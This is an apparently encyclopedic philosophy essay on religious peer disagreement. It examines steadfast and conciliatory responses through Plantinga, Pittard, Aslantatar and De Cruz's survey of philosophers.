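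Religious experience could favour one side if it produced something outsiders could check. If people who saw visions in one religion regularly learned facts they had no ordinary way of knowing, and people in other religions did not, believers in the first religion could cite that record as evidence. Lougheed suggests more generally that scientific studies of religious experience might one day give one side an advantage.

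### A sense of God that works properly

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga defends belief in God without relying on arguments or unusual experiences. Following Calvin, he holds that people have an inborn sense of God. It might lead someone who sees a mountain range to believe that God made it, or someone who has done wrong to believe that God disapproves. He thinks these people don't infer that God exists, just as we don't infer that the past was real.

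When philosophers use this idea to explain disagreement, the argument has roughly this form:

1. If God exists, he has probably given people a sense that produces belief in him when it works properly.
2. A belief that comes from a properly working sense can be knowledge, even if the person has no argument for it.
3. Sin has damaged this sense in everyone, and God has repaired it in some people.
4. So, if God exists, people who reject true beliefs about him are worse placed to judge than people who accept them.

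Muslims can say almost the same. According to Turner, the theologian Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) taught that humans have a natural disposition to believe in God. He held that signs in nature and in the Qur'an awaken it, and that a bad environment or bad actions can block it. Christians and Muslims could each say that this disposition works only partly in the other group.

An atheist can't appeal to a sense of God, but can give a similar account of why believers' judgment has gone wrong: a readiness to see agents and a religious upbringing mislead them, and a scientific education corrects the mistake. Dormandy describes another secular version, in which members of a community trust one another's judgment because they share good values, and distrust outsiders who lack them.

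A defender of Plantinga can object to the test. A drunk man and a sober man may both sincerely say they are sober, but that doesn't mean the sober man should doubt his sobriety. In the same way, if God really has repaired a Christian's sense of him, it may not matter that other people wrongly think they have had the same help.

If Plantinga is right about what makes a belief knowledge, critics can't show that Christians lack knowledge of God merely by pointing out that they have no argument. But a sober man can check that he is sober by walking in a straight line, breathing into a tester, or recalling what he drank. If he had no such evidence, and knew that half of the people who felt sober were drunk, he ought to be less sure that he was sober.

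Believers also can't dismiss disagreement just by saying that their belief is not an inference. Someone who seems to see the dean on the lawn isn't inferring anything either, but if another person sees no one there, they can't assume that the other person's eyes are at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone whose friend says one and one make five, however, needn't worry much. A sense of God, if we have one, seems more like sight than like simple arithmetic, because it can be damaged.

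Dormandy worries that if a community discounts outsiders in advance, its members may stop noticing their own mistakes, even if most of their beliefs are true. For example, a religious community with true beliefs about God might ignore outsiders' reports that its leaders had abused people. Dormandy accepts that scientists can dismiss people who think the Earth is flat. But scientists routinely look for mistakes in one another's work, and most people outside science accept their methods. Religious communities rarely have methods that outsiders accept.

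A more modest version of the idea is that God may have chosen not to reveal himself to some people, for reasons we can't guess. Turner supports this in *Skeptical Theistic Steadfastness* with a comparison borrowed from Alston. A beginner who sees no reason for a chess champion's move shouldn't conclude that there was none. So a theist might say that God has given her something an atheist lacks, even if the atheist is as intelligent and honest as she is.

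Turner concludes that the theist still could not ignore the disagreement completely. If everyone believed in God, that would be evidence for God, so the existence of well-qualified unbelievers must be at least slight evidence against God. He also notes that we might expect a loving God to answer someone who sincerely looks for him. Turner thinks the theist can keep her belief but should hold it a little less firmly, for example by lowering her confidence from 0.8 to 0.7.

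Even this small reduction may not be enough, because the appeal to God's hidden reasons can support contradictory beliefs. A Christian could say that God has not yet shown Muslims that he is a Trinity, and a Muslim could say that God has not yet shown Christians that he isn't. The appeal also makes it harder to argue from religious experience to God's existence, because if we can't predict to whom God would reveal himself, we can't easily say that people's experiences are what we should expect if he exists.

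### Religions with their own standards of good judgment

People who disagree about religion often also disagree about what qualifies someone to judge religious claims, whereas two civil engineers who disagree about a bridge will usually agree about what training an engineer needs. Some Buddhists hold that people can come to appreciate that there is no lasting self only through long practice in meditation. Some Christians, following the apostle Paul, hold that seeing the truth of their message requires insight from God, and that scholarship doesn't help.

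The American philosopher John Pittard draws a conclusion from this that favours steadfastness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in detail, and its main steps are these:

1. You should move a long way towards an opponent only if you have strong reason to trust their judgment.
2. In many religious disputes, the two sides have no shared standard of good judgment, so neither has a strong independent reason to trust the other.
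3. A religion's own standards often give its followers no strong reason to trust outsiders either.
4. So in many religious disputes, you needn't move a long way.

Premise 1 is close to Christensen's answer to the radical sceptic.

Premise 3 is not true of every religion. If theists thought selfless love made someone a good judge of religion, they would have to take seriously the opinions of the many loving atheists. Pittard answers that religious qualifications are often hard to observe, as purity of heart is. Other qualifications are found mostly in people who were already sympathetic to the religion. Few people spend years in Buddhist meditation unless Buddhism already attracts them, so few experienced meditators will reject it.

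For the same reason, their agreement is weak evidence that meditation reveals the truth. A better test would be to persuade a random group of sceptics to meditate for ten years and see what they came to believe. But a Christian could ask for the same test with ten years of daily prayer, and each practice might well lead people to the beliefs of its own tradition.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a sexist could use the same reasoning to dismiss a woman's opinion, because by his standards women are poor judges. A defender of Pittard can reply that the sexist's mistake is his sexism, which he had before the disagreement began. Lackey answers that dismissing an opponent for a bad reason is still a bad response to disagreement. She seems right. At the least, a believer needs good grounds for the standard beyond the fact that the religion teaches it.

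Anybody whose worldview includes a standard of good judgment can use Pittard's argument. An atheist who values philosophical skill above all can use it to discount pious people who have never studied philosophy. This doesn't make the argument invalid, because Pittard claims only that neither side has strong reason to trust the other. But a lack of reason to trust the other side is not a reason to trust one's own. Suppose two carpenters measure a plank with homemade rulers and get different lengths. Neither has reason to trust the other's ruler, but neither can show that their own is accurate by measuring the plank with it again.

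The argument also has the surprising consequence, which Pittard accepts, that disagreeing with a like-minded person can be a stronger reason for doubt than disagreeing with an outsider. Two Catholic theologians who agree about almost everything have good reason to trust each other, so if they disagree over a fine point of doctrine, both should become less sure of their views. Disagreeing with a Muslim about whether God is a Trinity might require them to lower their confidence much less. Yet people with the same training are also more likely to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to listen to outsiders.

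### A rule that both sides can follow

Aslantatar (2025), in *Conciliationism as Epistemic Concession in Religious Peer Disagreement*, defends steadfastness without claiming that one side has a special advantage. He argues that you may keep a religious belief after learning that a peer rejects it if you meet four conditions:

- Your evidence still supports the belief within your own way of interpreting it.
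- You have no defeater other than the disagreement itself.
- Your confidence is still above a reasonable threshold, which depends on how much is at stake.
- You judge that your justification is at least as strong as your peer's.

Aslantatar argues that, without these conditions, conciliationism can lead to widespread scepticism and give evidence too small a role. That is a fair objection to the idea that any disagreement should make people suspend judgment. But the second condition rules out in advance the conciliationist claim that disagreement can be a defeater. The fourth is easy for both sides to meet, since a Christian and a Muslim may each judge that their own justification is at least as strong as the other's.

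Suppose that 100 pairs of peers disagree about yes-or-no questions, and that all 200 people meet the conditions and stay 90% confident. One person in each pair is right, so people who follow the rule in such disputes are right half the time, although they expect to be right 90% of the time. Someone who knows that the rule works this badly for people in their position needs a reason to expect it to work better for them, even if they consider their own evidence and not the group's success rate, as a defender could say they should.

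### How philosophers say they respond

In November and December 2014, De Cruz asked 518 academic philosophers what matters most in deciding whether someone is a peer in a religious dispute. Sixty per cent chose intellectual virtues, such as being thoughtful and attentive. Only 17% chose having the same evidence, and 12% chose being equally likely to be wrong, the definition Elga prefers.

When asked about disagreement with a peer in general, 54.1% of the philosophers surveyed said that you must give weight to the peer's opinion, and 23.7% said that you need not. The rest gave another answer, often that it depends on the case. Most philosophers gave the same answer for religion, but 8.6% said that you must give weight to a peer's opinion in general but need not in religion. Only 1.4% said the reverse.

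De Cruz also asked philosophers about religious opponents they did not consider peers. Of the respondents, 71.1% thought they were better placed than their opponent, and only 2.4% thought their opponent was better placed. She connects this with the common tendency to rate oneself above average.

In the survey, atheists were more likely than theists to think themselves better placed to judge, though the difference was clear only among people who did not specialise in philosophy of religion. De Cruz suggests that theists may more often argue about subtle points of theology, where it is harder to feel superior. Pittard's argument might lead us to expect the opposite result, but the survey is only weak evidence against him, because his argument concerns what religious standards allow, and professional philosophers may not use those standards at work.

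The sample was also self-selected. De Cruz recruited people through philosophy blogs and a mailing list, and the subject probably attracted philosophers interested in religion. About half of the participants were atheists, compared with 73% in the PhilPapers survey, which concentrated on leading departments. The results show how some philosophers think about disagreement, but not how most believers do or which response is correct.

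### Four ways to respond

Someone who finds no good ground for discounting their opponents has several options, and they don't all involve giving up religion or atheism.

A person can become less confident in a belief without giving it up. De Cruz gives the example of an atheist whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.7 after thinking about the able philosophers who believe in God. She holds that people needn't become agnostics, because their background properly affects how they judge evidence. Dormandy recommends giving roughly equal weight to private or community-based evidence and to evidence that outsiders accept, then judging by the total. This takes both kinds into account, but it leaves open how to compare a vision with an argument, and the total should include visions from other religions.

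Suspending judgment suits someone who thinks their opponents are as well placed to judge as they are and who finds no other reason to favor either side. Dormandy objects that if everyone did this, we would lose a great deal of knowledge about religion, morality and politics. But we would lose that knowledge only if we had it in the first place, and that is hard to establish on questions with no agreed way to check the answers.

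A believer facing disagreement can give up the disputed details and keep what her opponents also accept. Suppose a Christian has a credence of 0.8 that God is a Trinity and 0.1 that there is some other High God. Disagreement with Jewish and Muslim scholars might lower the first figure to 0.4 and raise the second to 0.5, but her credence in a High God would still be 0.9. Disagreement with atheists would lower that too, and she might have to settle for an even vaguer claim.

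A person can live by a religion without being confident that it is true. Alston distinguished believing a claim from accepting it, which means choosing to treat it as true when deciding how to act. For example, a rescue team might think there is a 40% chance that a missing hiker is in the north valley and a 30% chance for each of two other valleys. If the team can search only one valley, it should search the north one, even though the hiker is probably in one of the others.

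Religious commitment may be reasonable in a similar way if a religious life is valuable enough. Holley argues that living such a life tends to produce belief, and that people who guard against coming to believe can't fully take part. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acceptance may stop being reasonable if a person's credence is too low. People also disagree about the practical reasons for religion, such as Pascal's wager, and some critics think religion does more harm than good.

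Researchers have studied health as a practical reason to be religious. Lougheed cites findings that people who attend services at least once a week tend to have fewer illnesses and live longer, though healthier people may also find it easier to attend. He stresses that such benefits are not evidence that a religion is true. Similarly, a rich traveller who enjoys flying first class has a practical reason to disbelieve in climate change, but that enjoyment is not evidence against it. If the health benefits come from regular worship and company, they are a reason to join some religious community, but not to prefer one religion to another.
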